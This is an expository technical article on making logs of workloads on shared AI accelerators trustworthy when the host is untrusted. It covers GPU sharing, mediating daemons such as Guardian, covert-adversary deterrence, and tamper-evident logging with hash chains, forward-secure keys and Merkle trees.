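# Trustworthy logs of workloads on shared AI accelerators when the host is untrusted

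## What runs on a shared accelerator, and why might its owner's log be doubted?

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. It depends on a host, an ordinary computer with its own operating system and administrator, to prepare the work, send it to the accelerator and collect the results. Most records of what an accelerator has done therefore come from software on the host, and whoever controls the host can usually change or withhold them.

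People other than an accelerator's owner increasingly rely on records of what it ran. Customers pay for computation they cannot watch, and researchers have proposed rules on large AI training runs that governments could enforce only if they knew what the chips had been doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists verifying compute workloads among the field's unsolved technical problems. One natural proposal is a mediating daemon, a background process that receives all requests to an accelerator and can schedule, check and log them. An outsider's reason to believe the daemon's log depends on where in a request's path the daemon records it and on who controls that point.

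### From a PyTorch program to the chip

When a program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, the call goes first to ATen, PyTorch's library for array operations. ATen's dispatch system routes each operation to the ordinary processor, to Apple's graphics hardware or to CUDA, Nvidia's programming interface for its GPUs (Red Hat, *Understanding ATen*, 2026). For a matrix multiplication, ATen often calls a vendor library such as cuBLAS, which selects a suitable GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator. Simpler operations skip the library. In both cases, the host then calls a function in the CUDA runtime library that launches the kernel. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) traced this chain on Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs. PyTorch's profiler timestamped the Python operation, the ATen operation,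 the runtime call and the GPU kernel, and supplied identifiers that link each to the next. Software can therefore record work at any of these layers, and an analyst can match one layer's records against another's.

The path below the runtime library is harder to see. Nvidia's driver has a closed-source part that runs inside the user's program and an open-source part that runs in the operating-system kernel. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) worked out what the closed part sends to the chip. The driver translates the request into hardware commands and writes them to an area of memory called the pushbuffer. It adds their address and length to a queue, then writes to a GPU register called the doorbell. The GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to its compute or copy engines.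 The operating-system kernel sets up the memory mappings beforehand but takes no part in individual launches, because going through it would add delay. A log kept in the operating-system kernel would therefore record that a program had opened the GPU, but almost nothing of what the program then did with it.

Yan and colleagues closed this gap by modifying the open part of the driver. Each write to the doorbell now pauses the program so that the operating-system kernel can read the new commands in full before they go out. They built this driver to study performance, but it suggests that a host can keep a full record of submitted commands. However, an administrator who can install a recording driver can also remove it.

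Recording can also take place on the accelerator or beyond it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the accelerator's memory, the GPU kernels sent to it, the network traffic between accelerators and the power they draw.

| Point in the path | What a record there could contain | Who normally controls the point |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch program | operations, sizes of the data, name of the model | user |
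| CUDA runtime library | GPU kernel launches, memory copies | user and host administrator |
| Driver and doorbell | raw hardware commands | host administrator |
| Accelerator firmware and counters | activity of the chip, contents of its memory | chip vendor, with host access to counters |
| Network links and power supply | traffic between accelerators, electricity drawn | whoever has physical access |

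The chip's own counters are not currently a reliable substitute for the owner's log, even though they sit outside the host's software. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), current commercial GPUs, including the high-end H100 data-centre chip, have no tamper-evident log of their use, and a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress their counters.

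### Why owners share accelerators, and what counts as a workload

Owners share accelerators because most programs leave them largely idle. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored 319 GPUs at a university for ten days in the fall of 2024. Half of the 7,399 jobs kept less than 5% of the GPU's processors busy on average. The cluster used 29% of its computing capacity, while the median job that asked for several GPUs waited two days to start. *DeepShare* (2026) reports 19.8% on another university cluster and cites figures of 25% to 52% from production systems. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, found that Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace had set aside 17.7% of its GPUs for models that received 1.35% of the requests. They cut the number of GPUs needed for one group of models from 1,192 to 213 by letting several models take turns on each GPU.

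Programs can share a GPU by taking turns or by running side by side. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) compares Nvidia's two mechanisms for running them side by side. Multi-Process Service (MPS) divides only the computing units, while Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the memory as well. Sharing makes the log harder to keep, because a record of when the chip was busy no longer identifies whose work it was, as it would on an unshared GPU. In *Aegaeon*, for example, up to seven models share one GPU, and the system can switch between them in the middle of an answer.

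It also matters what the log counts as one workload. The smallest candidate is a single GPU kernel launch. A forward pass, which runs an input through a model once, involves many launches. When a language model answers a prompt, one forward pass over the whole prompt produces the first token (a word or piece of a word), and each later pass produces one more. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted about 850 launches in a forward pass of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. For OLMoE, which routes each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, they counted about 9,300 per generated token. A job, the unit a user submits to a cluster's scheduler, specifies a program, a number of accelerators and a time limit. A training run can span many jobs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the largest training runs as occupying hundreds or thousands of accelerators for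 weeks or months.

A log that listed the name of every GPU kernel launched would be enormous and still reveal little about the model or the data. Generating ten tokens with OLMoE took 93,053 launches, which would fill about 9 megabytes at 100 bytes an entry, but involved only 222 distinct kernel names. A log of jobs is compact but leaves out what happened inside them. For example, in the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, 0.6% of jobs held a GPU for more than eight hours and never used it.

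### Provers and verifiers

In Shavit's terms, now common in this literature, the prover operates the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the verifier wants evidence for those claims. How much evidence the verifier can demand depends a good deal on who the two parties are.

A tenant may distrust a cloud provider. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a customer who cannot inspect the machine they rent. The provider reports a chip model, a region and a price, and the customer has to judge whether the chip is the advertised one and whether the job has moved elsewhere. Customers who buy a model's output see even less. Providers charge by the token, and *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider can misreport the number of tokens and the user cannot tell. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a scheme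 that ties the deployed model, the execution, the metered usage and the charge to the same request.

A regulator may distrust a company. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers report each customer's use of computing power twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. The reported quantity is the number of arithmetic operations:

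compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

The provider gathers the allocation logs and billing records, does the calculation, adds up the jobs and submits the report. Checking the report against billed hours would catch careless mistakes, but it would be less effective against a provider that wanted to mislead, since the provider also keeps the bills. Still, a regulator has the legal power to require records and punish false ones.

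A state that distrusts another state has no such backing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work even against a state determined to conceal violations, without exposing its models, data or code. That state, the prover, may control the data centre, its staff and perhaps some of the suppliers. As a precedent for such verification, Shavit cites Russia's consent to random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. The verifier may have to bring its own instrument. In the experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the operator controls the software on the GPU and declares what it ran, while the verifier controls a probe on the GPU's power supply.

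### The covert adversary

The evidence a verifier needs also depends on how the prover is likely to behave. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can, or a malicious one, which may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell defined a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation.

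Their definition gives each protocol a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. Cheating may still succeed, but the designer can choose ε. In their own protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens and inspects one at random, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies give ε = 9/10 but take more computation.

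Shavit applies the idea to AI training in a stricter form, in which the prover breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Aumann and Lindell let the adversary weigh the risk against the gain, which is probably closer to how a company or a state would decide. If undetected cheating brings a gain G, detection brings a penalty P, and the probability of detection is ε, then cheating has a positive expected gain only while (1 − ε)G > εP, or ε < G/(G + P). When the penalty is nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to deter. A regulator can raise P by law, but between states P may amount to little more than the collapse of the agreement, so ε would have to be much higher.

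A verifier facing such an adversary can check a random sample instead of every item. If a fraction f of the items is false and the verifier checks n items at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of items false, 69 checks give an even chance of finding one and 300 give about 95%, and these numbers are nearly the same for ten thousand items as for a million. The calculation assumes that checking a false item always reveals that it is false. It also assumes that the prover cannot predict which items will be checked, which is why Monfared and colleagues send some of their test challenges to a GPU at random times.

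Random sampling also requires that the false item be among those the verifier samples from. Sampling entries from a log can expose a false entry but not a missing one. Shavit therefore has inspectors sample the prover's chips instead of its list of jobs, and adds supply-chain monitoring so that the prover cannot understate how many chips it has.

### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

A log can thus be wrong in more than one way. The following invented log covers one day on a server with eight accelerators.

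| Entry | Time | Tenant | Accelerators | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00–12:00 | A | 0–3 | inference with model M |
| 2 | 09:00–17:00 | B | 4–7 | training of model N |
| 3 | 13:00–17:00 | C | 0–3 | inference with model M |

Integrity means that nobody has altered or removed entries already in the log. Suppose entry 2 mistakenly gave 16:00 as the job's end time, and the administrator later overwrote it with the correct time. Every job has an entry and every entry is true, but integrity has failed. An outsider who learns of the change cannot tell whether it corrected the entry or falsified it.

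Completeness means that every workload that ran has an entry. Suppose that tenant B trained another model on all eight accelerators from 18:00 to 23:00 and the host never logged it. The three existing entries would still be true and unaltered. A reader couldn't detect the omission from the log alone, because the log would look the same if the accelerators had been idle for those five hours.

Accuracy means that an entry describes the computation that took place. Suppose tenant C was training a model and entry 3 was false when the host wrote it. The log is then inaccurate, even though every job has an entry and nobody has changed any of them.

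Even an honest cloud provider's log can be inaccurate. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports the share of time the GPU spends running any kernel or copying data. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a program using only one of an A100 GPU's 108 processors can therefore register as 100% utilization. A provider that put this number into the export-control formula above could, in the extreme case, overstate a customer's computation about a hundredfold.

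Which property matters most depends on what the prover stands to gain. A cloud provider that bills by usage profits from inflated entries, so its tenants mainly need accuracy. A company hiding a forbidden training run benefits from a missing or misleading entry. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for verification between states, where the verifier must confirm both that declared uses are what the prover claims and that there are no undeclared uses. Whether an omission makes a log inaccurate or incomplete also depends on whether the log records jobs or launches. If tenant B had run a second model inside job 2, a log of jobs would still be complete but no longer accurate, whereas a log of launches that left out the second model's GPU kernels would be incomplete.

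### Hashes, signatures, commitments and trusted hardware

Proposals for stronger logs use a few tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A verifier who received the hash of Monday's log that evening can check on Friday whether the log has changed since then.

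A signer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. This check doesn't establish whether the message is true, so a host that holds the secret key can produce a valid signature for a false log.

A commitment lets a prover fix data in advance without revealing them. The prover typically hashes the data together with a random number and gives the verifier the hash. If the prover later discloses the data and the number, the verifier can recompute the hash and check that nothing has changed. Shavit's proposal uses hashes similarly, so that a developer can account for a training run without handing over the model.

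A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data are meant to be safe even from the host's operating system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the form now common in clouds, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that neither the administrator nor the software managing the virtual machines can read it. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100 generation. The protection covers the secrecy and integrity of data in use but not availability, so the host can still stop the protected software and any logging it does. It also does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip.

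Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about which software or firmware it is running. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the chip signs its attestation reports with a key derived from that identity key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the reported firmware with an approved version, so it relies on the manufacturer instead of the owner. But approved firmware can run both permitted and forbidden workloads. As Monfared and colleagues note, attestation and partitioning tools such as MIG do not show how anyone uses the GPU's resources.

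## What can a daemon that controls access to an accelerator record?

Ordinarily, each program sends its own commands to the GPU. With a mediating daemon, only the daemon may use the GPU. Programs send their requests to the daemon, which carries them out and returns the results. Since the daemon has to read each request to carry it out, it can also record the request.

Engineers call this arrangement API remoting. A library inside the program takes the place of CUDA, catches each call and forwards it to a server process on the same machine or another. *Gleam* (2026), which uses the technique to lend GPUs to nearby devices over a local network, notes that the program's source code needs no changes. The daemon is a large program. *KREX* (2026), a system for benchmarking GPU kernels on shared Nvidia and AMD chips, has about 20,000 lines of code for intercepting and dispatching calls, plus 41,000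 machine-generated lines that forward Nvidia's functions.

### How Guardian handles a request

In *Guardian*, Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) built a daemon of this kind to let several tenants use one GPU at the same time without reading or overwriting each other's data. Nearly everything an audit log would need passes through their system, although they did not design it to produce one.

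When a program starts, Guardian loads a library called grdLib in place of Nvidia's CUDA libraries. If the program needs a CUDA function that grdLib lacks, the program fails to start. This helps with logging because an unsupported request stops the program instead of going unrecorded.

grdLib catches calls to the CUDA runtime and driver libraries, the lowest layers that programs normally call. Earlier systems also caught calls to high-level libraries such as cuBLAS and treated each one as a single unit, which hid what happened inside. For example, when a program asks cuBLAS for the position of the largest element in a vector, cuBLAS makes five lower-level calls, including a GPU kernel launch and a memory copy. Working at the lower level also reduced the number of functions to handle from about 1,600 to about 400. The main difficulty was a set of undocumented functions inside CUDA. PyTorch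 and Caffe, an older machine learning framework, rely on more than 90 of them, and Guardian's designers had to write replacements.

*SigmaTrace* (2026), which describes a tool for observing communication between machines, reports that preloading a library does not catch all calls to the CUDA driver library, because programs reach most of the driver library's functions through undocumented tables. The tool therefore intercepts the functions that supply those tables. A logging daemon would probably also need updating whenever Nvidia changed its software.

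grdLib forwards the calls to grdManager, the only process with access to the GPU. grdManager first reserves all of the GPU's memory and divides it into partitions, one for each application. Every application must state at the start how much memory it needs. A table lists each application's identifier and the starting address and size of its partition. When an application asks for memory, grdManager allocates it inside the partition. When it asks to copy data, grdManager checks the addresses against the table before making the copy.

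Launches need a different kind of check, because a GPU kernel computes its own memory addresses while it runs. Guardian therefore modifies the code in advance. Nvidia's compiler packages GPU kernels in an intermediate language called PTX, which is available even in closed-source libraries. Guardian extracts the PTX and inserts two instructions before each read or write. They replace an address *a* with

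a′ = (a AND mask) OR base

*base* is the start of the tenant's partition, and *mask* keeps only the digits that give a position within it. For a 16-megabyte partition that starts at 0x7fa2d0000000, the mask is 0x000000ffffff. Suppose a GPU kernel tries to write to 0x7fa1d0000010, in another tenant's partition. The AND with *mask* leaves 0x10, and the OR with *base* turns this into 0x7fa2d0000010, which is inside the kernel's own partition.

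Guardian can limit the damage from a stray write to the data of the tenant that made it, but this method does not report the attempt, so a log would not show it. Guardian can also detect violations by comparing each address with the limits of the tenant's partition, but programs then take about 1.7 times as long.

At run time, grdManager looks up the modified version of the requested GPU kernel, adds the base and mask to its arguments and launches it. grdManager takes requests from the tenants in rotation. Each tenant's requests run in order, but requests from different tenants can run at the same time.

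### What mediation costs

Guardian made training and inference in Caffe and PyTorch 4% to 12% slower, and 9% on average, compared with unmodified CUDA. A daemon that only kept a log could omit the memory checks. Without them, the overhead was 3.7% to 10% for three small image networks in Caffe and averaged 5.5% for three larger ones in PyTorch. Much of the overhead therefore comes from intercepting and forwarding calls, which a logging daemon can't avoid.

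When several programs shared the GPU, Guardian was 4.84% slower on average than Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS). With its checks turned off, it was almost exactly as fast as MPS. Guardian was 23% faster than letting programs take turns, according to the paper's evaluation, but the paper's introduction gives 37%.

These results come from two GPUs with 12 and 16 gigabytes of memory, and from networks much smaller than current language models. Finding the modified GPU kernel and extending its arguments added 957 processor cycles to each launch, which otherwise takes about 9,000 cycles. A model such as OLMoE makes 9,300 launches per token, so this would add about 3 milliseconds of work per token on a 3-gigahertz processor, not counting the messages between processes. We would need measurements on such models to know how much of that delay users would notice.

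### Scheduling without seeing the requests

A host can also decide who uses an accelerator without seeing individual requests, as it does in the common methods of sharing. By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns. *Breaking the Tradeoff*, by Liu, Qiao and colleagues, explains how, based on the open-source part of the driver. The driver groups each process's command queues and passes a list of the groups to firmware on the GPU. The firmware sets the hardware to rotate through the list, and the hardware fetches the GPU kernels itself. Gu and colleagues observed that programs interact with the part of the driver in the operating-system kernel mainly when they initialize CUDA, open a channel to the GPU or release memory, so these are the events a log kept there could record.

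According to Nvidia's documentation, MPS clients on GPUs since the Volta generation submit work directly to the hardware rather than through the MPS server, which only manages some shared resources. Pavlidakis and colleagues instead describe the server as executing its clients' GPU kernels. The server logs when a client connects and exits, but not what the client ran. MPS can also make other records less informative. Nvidia's *When to Use MPS* warns that monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi attribute all clients' activity to the server process.

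Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can split a chip into up to seven partitions, and according to Nvidia's guide, a cluster's scheduler can assign jobs to each one as if it were a separate GPU. The host can log which tenant held each partition. This solves much of the problem of attributing work on a shared chip, but the host can see no more of the work inside a partition than it could on a whole GPU.

Liu and colleagues' own system, Ghost, puts more control in the driver. It can limit a process's memory, shorten its turns or suspend it. To track memory, Ghost redirects allocations so that the first use of each page causes a fault that the driver handles, which adds about 1% overhead. It also counts launches and periodically checks how many have finished. This gives a running count of submitted, finished and pending GPU kernels for each process, but no record of which kernels they were. Ghost deliberately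 leaves the dispatch of individual kernels to the hardware. In Liu and colleagues' tests, XSched, a scheduler that intervenes in every launch, kept the GPU's computing units 86.0% busy, compared with 99.8% for the driver's native switching.

| Method | Who schedules the GPU | Who sees each request | What the host could log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | firmware and hardware | the program only | which processes opened the GPU, and when |
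| MPS | hardware | the program only | when each client connected and exited |
| MIG | hardware, within each partition | the program only | which tenant held which partition |
| Ghost | driver and hardware together | the program; Ghost counts launches | memory and number of GPU kernels per process |
| Guardian | the daemon | the program and the daemon | each allocation, copy and launch |

### Agents that only observe

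Some software records GPU activity in detail without controlling it. *ARGUS* (2026) continuously records the name, launch time, duration and queue of each GPU kernel on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. It uses CUPTI, Nvidia's interface for performance tools, and runs inside the training process without changes to the user's code. Such a record can include the device, start and end times in nanoseconds, launch size and an identifier linking the kernel to the call that launched it, according to Nvidia's *CUpti_ActivityKernel Struct Reference*.

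An observing agent can have better information about timing than a mediating daemon, which can record when it submitted a request but not necessarily when the GPU ran it. KREX, for instance, counts submissions on Nvidia GPUs and counts completions only on AMD GPUs. But if an observer such as ARGUS stopped, training would continue without a record, whereas Guardian's tenants can't use the GPU if grdManager stops. An observer also has no way to refuse a request it can't interpret.

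Nvidia's own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, records much less than ARGUS. The service is now generally available and uses an agent on each host to read the machine's state and send it to the cloud. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent reports details such as the GPU's serial number and its driver and firmware versions once per machine, or when something changes. It also regularly reports power, temperature, memory in use, hardware errors, traffic between GPUs and the share of time that the chip's matrix units were busy. The document lists no field for a tenant, job, GPU kernel or model, so the data can show how heavily a GPU was used, but not who used it or what it ran.

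The hardware signs only part of this information. Each GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, which an Nvidia service checks daily or on demand. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence otherwise supports. Nvidia describes no such signature for the usage data, which reach the cloud service through the agent on the host. A regulator would therefore have to trust the host for usage figures. Nvidia also said in an earlier announcement that the service was optional and that the customer managed the data.

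### A sample entry and the size of the log

A mediating daemon could record much more. The following invented entry describes one launch.

| Field | Example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 48,210,377 | 8 |
| Time | 30 November 2026, 14:02:07.318204 | 8 |
| Tenant | B | 16 |
| Accelerator | 5 | 4 |
| Hash of the GPU kernel's code | 9f3c…71e0 | 32 |
| Launch size | 48 × 32 × 1 blocks of 256 × 1 × 1 threads | 24 |
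| Memory in use by tenant | 11.2 GB | 8 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

*WarpGuard* (2026), which checks the path a program takes through its code, produces a similar record. For each launch, it sends the verifier a counter, a hash of the GPU kernel's instructions, the launch size and the place in the program that made the call. Guardian could supply the tenant and memory fields from its partition table and its record of allocations. It would not need to hash the code at every launch, because grdManager loads the GPU kernels once and could store their hashes in the table it already consults. It should hash the original code, because the modified version would not match the libraries Nvidia publishes.

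If each launch adds a 100-byte entry, a billion launches would produce 100 gigabytes of log. The smaller training runs in Guardian's evaluation made up to 142 million launches, which would produce about 14 gigabytes, and the larger ones made billions. On the test machine, launching and executing a GPU kernel took about 27,000 processor cycles, or 9 microseconds. At that rate, a GPU in constant use would generate about 960 gigabytes of log a day.

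The daemon could shrink the log considerably, because programs such as OLMoE launch the same few GPU kernels repeatedly. It could store each kernel's hash once and refer to it by a short number, or write one entry per minute for each kernel with a count of its launches. For OLMoE's 222 distinct kernels, the per-minute counts would take up about 32 megabytes a day. But counts discard the order of the launches, which an analyst might need to identify the kind of computation. Another option is to keep the full log on site and send the verifier only a hash of it.

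### What the entries leave out

Suppose the hash in the sample entry belongs to a matrix multiplication from cuBLAS. A verifier who recognizes it knows which code tenant B launched, and the launch size gives some idea of how large the matrices were. But training, inference and many scientific simulations all multiply matrices, so the entry doesn't reveal the purpose of the work. With a long series of entries, an analyst could probably often tell training from inference, because training also runs GPU kernels that compute gradients and update the model's weights. But the log would look much the same whether the model was trained on novels or chemistry papers, as long as its architecture and the size of its inputs did not change.

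The model and the data reach the GPU through memory copies, and a launch refers to them mainly by address. A daemon like grdManager also handles the copies and could hash their contents, though hashing would take extra time. A hash would identify a model only if the verifier already had a hash of exactly the same weights. A single training step changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a verifier could not tell from the log whether two different hashes belonged to closely related models.

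To identify the code, the verifier would also need reference hashes for each version of each library on each type of chip, because compiled code differs between generations of GPU. Pavlidakis and colleagues count about 28,000 GPU kernels in PyTorch and about 4,100 in cuBLAS. If a company wrote its own kernels, their hashes would match none of the references, and the log would show only that the same unknown code had run a certain number of times.

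### What if the host's administrator is dishonest?

Guardian and Ghost protect tenants from one another, but both depend on an honest host. Pavlidakis's thesis, *Transparent Spatial Sharing of Multiple and Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2024), assumes that the GPU and its driver are trustworthy and describes the manager as a trusted process. Liu and colleagues trust the host's operating-system kernel, the driver and the GPU's firmware, and treat only the tenants as potential attackers. WarpGuard takes its launch counter from the operating system. GPU TEEs and a system called Honeycomb start from different assumptions, but a daemon alone has no protection against its machine's administrator.

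This assumption is reasonable for some verifiers. If a regulator trusts a cloud provider but suspects its customers, the regulator could learn a good deal from the daemon's log, because the customers don't control the daemon. If the suspect is the provider, or a company that runs its own data centre, the prover controls the daemon and the log is much weaker evidence.

The log is complete only if workloads can't reach the accelerator without going through the daemon. The host enforces that rule, so a dishonest administrator can let some workloads bypass the daemon and go unrecorded. Sequence numbers don't reveal the omission, because the daemon numbers only the requests it receives. A logging system must at least prevent work from running when the daemon is absent, which not all existing software does. Nvidia recommends a setting that makes the MPS server the single point of arbitration for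 a GPU, but a program that finds no MPS daemon runs without MPS. That is sensible for a tool meant to improve performance, but in an audit system it would let work run without being logged.

The verifier also has to assume that the daemon on the host is the one it approved. Publishing the source code lets outsiders check how the daemon should behave, but not which program is running. If the administrator has replaced the daemon, the new program may omit workloads or describe them falsely, so the verifier can't rely on the log to be complete or accurate. The new program could also alter past entries undetected, unless the verifier already holds a copy or a hash of them. Nvidia's signed measurements would not reveal the replacement, because they cover the GPU's firmware and configuration but not the software on the host.

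Even a genuine daemon that sees every request can record the wrong tenant. Nothing in a GPU kernel launch identifies a customer, so the daemon relies on the host's records of who owns each process. If those records are false, the log entry can have the right code, time and launch size but the wrong tenant. This matters little to a verifier measuring the total amount of training, but it could make an export-control report on a particular customer wrong. An honest host can also lose tenant identities through its configuration. For example, when MPS serves several users through one server, they all appear as root, the administrator's account. If tenants signed their job requests with their own keys, the host could not attribute a job to a customer who had not requested it. The verifier would still have to establish that each key belonged to a real customer and not to an account the host had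 invented.

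## Can cryptography protect a log on a machine its owner controls?

Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have worked on protecting a log's past entries from whoever controls the machine, mostly for ordinary computers that an intruder might take over. Their methods can expose changes to existing entries, in some cases even changes made by the machine's owner. But they can't show that the daemon wrote an entry for every workload.

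### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the daemon computes a hash for each entry eᵢ from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Since each hash depends on the one before it, hᵢ fixes the content and order of all entries up to eᵢ. A verifier who holds hᵢ can later ask for the entries, recompute the chain and check that the result matches hᵢ.

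Suppose a daemon logs the start and end of each job on a server with eight accelerators. Every ten minutes it sends the verifier the latest hash and the number of entries so far. This invented log shows only the first four characters of each hash.

| Entry | Time | Event | Hash | Verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Tenant A starts inference on accelerators 0–3 | 5c1e | |
| 2 | 09:06 | Tenant B starts training on accelerators 4–7 | b07d | 09:10: 2 entries, b07d |
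| 3 | 09:13 | Tenant A's job ends | 91f4 | |
| 4 | 09:17 | Tenant C starts inference on accelerators 0–3 | 2ea8 | 09:20: 4 entries, 2ea8 |
| 5 | 09:24 | Tenant B's job ends | d63b | 09:30: 5 entries, d63b |

If the administrator changes entry 2 from "training" to "inference" at 09:25, the second hash and all later ones change. A verifier who requests the log and recomputes the hashes will find that they no longer match b07d or 2ea8. The verifier needs the log because it can't learn anything about the entries from the hashes alone.

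If the administrator had made the same change at 09:08, the verifier would have received a hash of the altered log and found nothing wrong. Each entry therefore has an exposure window that lasts until the next hash leaves the machine, which here is at most ten minutes. Sending a 32-byte hash every second would shorten the window to at most a second, and the hashes would total less than 3 megabytes a day.

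Likewise, the administrator can delete the newest entries undetected only within this window. If the administrator removes entry 5 at 09:28, the other four still form a valid chain ending in 2ea8, the last hash the verifier received. If the administrator removes it after 09:30, the verifier would notice. The daemon should send a hash on schedule even when it has no new entries, and the verifier should investigate any missing hash. Otherwise an administrator could extend the window by blaming the network for missing hashes.

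### Keys that change with every entry

Some machines can contact a verifier only occasionally, which leaves their logs exposed for long periods. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the entries such a machine writes before an attacker takes it over. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank's computer.

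The logging machine starts with a secret key k₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the key can produce. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash:

tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The machine erases kᵢ as soon as it has computed kᵢ₊₁. An attacker who arrives after entry i finds only the new key and can't compute the old one from it, so they can't produce valid tags for altered versions of earlier entries. The trusted machine knows k₀, so it can recompute every key and check every tag. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) gives formal definitions and proofs for this property, known as forward security.

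Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also encrypts each entry with its own key. The trusted machine can then let an outside reader see only some types of entry, which could help a cloud provider whose log covers many tenants.

However, changing the keys does not reveal that the newest entries are missing. As Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out, the remaining entries still have valid tags, and the trusted machine doesn't know how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing record, but this helps only once the log is closed. Ma and Tsudik instead fold all the tags into a single running tag. In the notation of Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, the step is

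Tᵢ = Sign(kᵢ, eᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁)

The machine keeps only the latest tag, so the earlier tag that a shortened log would need no longer exists. However, a failed check does not show which entry is wrong. Nitro, a system built by Zhao and colleagues, therefore stores an encrypted copy of the running tag from time to time to narrow down where the change is.

All of these schemes assume that the machine is honest when logging begins. An owner who was dishonest from the start could keep k₀, compute every later key from it and produce valid tags for any version of the log. Schneier and Kelsey's list of possible uses includes a computer run by a marginally trusted person who might want to alter past entries, but that would work only if the hardware kept the keys from that person. Kelsey acknowledged this limit in an email reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), writing that cryptographic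 audit logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs ...".

Evolving keys are also less necessary in a data centre than in an electronic wallet. Schneier and Kelsey noted that a machine with a reliable, fast connection could send each entry to the trusted machine as it was written. Data centres normally have such a connection. For an accelerator log, frequently sending hashes to the verifier would probably provide most of the protection, and evolving keys would protect entries written between deliveries against an intruder.

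### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the party keeping the log is untrustworthy from the beginning, which is closer to what a regulator might assume about a company's data centre. Outside auditors must then check the log often. With a hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might require 800 megabytes of data. Crosby and Wallach reduced this to 3 kilobytes by using a Merkle tree.

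A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. With aᵢ = H(eᵢ), the first four entries of the example give

R₄ = H(H(a₁, a₂), H(a₃, a₄))

R₄ is the root of the tree, or the "tree head hash" in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. Changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose tenant C wants to know whether its job is in the log. The operator sends a membership proof, which consists of a₃ and H(a₁, a₂). Tenant C hashes its own entry to get a₄, combines it with these two values and checks that the result is R₄. Tenant C doesn't need to see any other tenant's entry, and the proof grows slowly with the log, since a tree of 80 million entries has only about 27 levels.

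A consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof, shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. After the fifth entry, the root becomes

R₅ = H(R₄, a₅)

An auditor who holds R₄ and R₅ needs only a₅ to check that the operator added an entry without changing the first four. For longer logs, the number of hashes needed again grows only with the height of the tree. Certificate Transparency, the public system of logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this form.

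These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The regulator's auditor might receive R₄, while tenant B's auditor receives the root of another log in which entry 2 is "inference". Each auditor would get valid proofs for its own version. They can discover the difference only by comparing roots, so Crosby and Wallach have them exchange the roots they receive, or have the operator publish each root. The operator also signs every root, so two different signed roots for the log's first four entries are proof of misconduct that the auditors can show to anyone.

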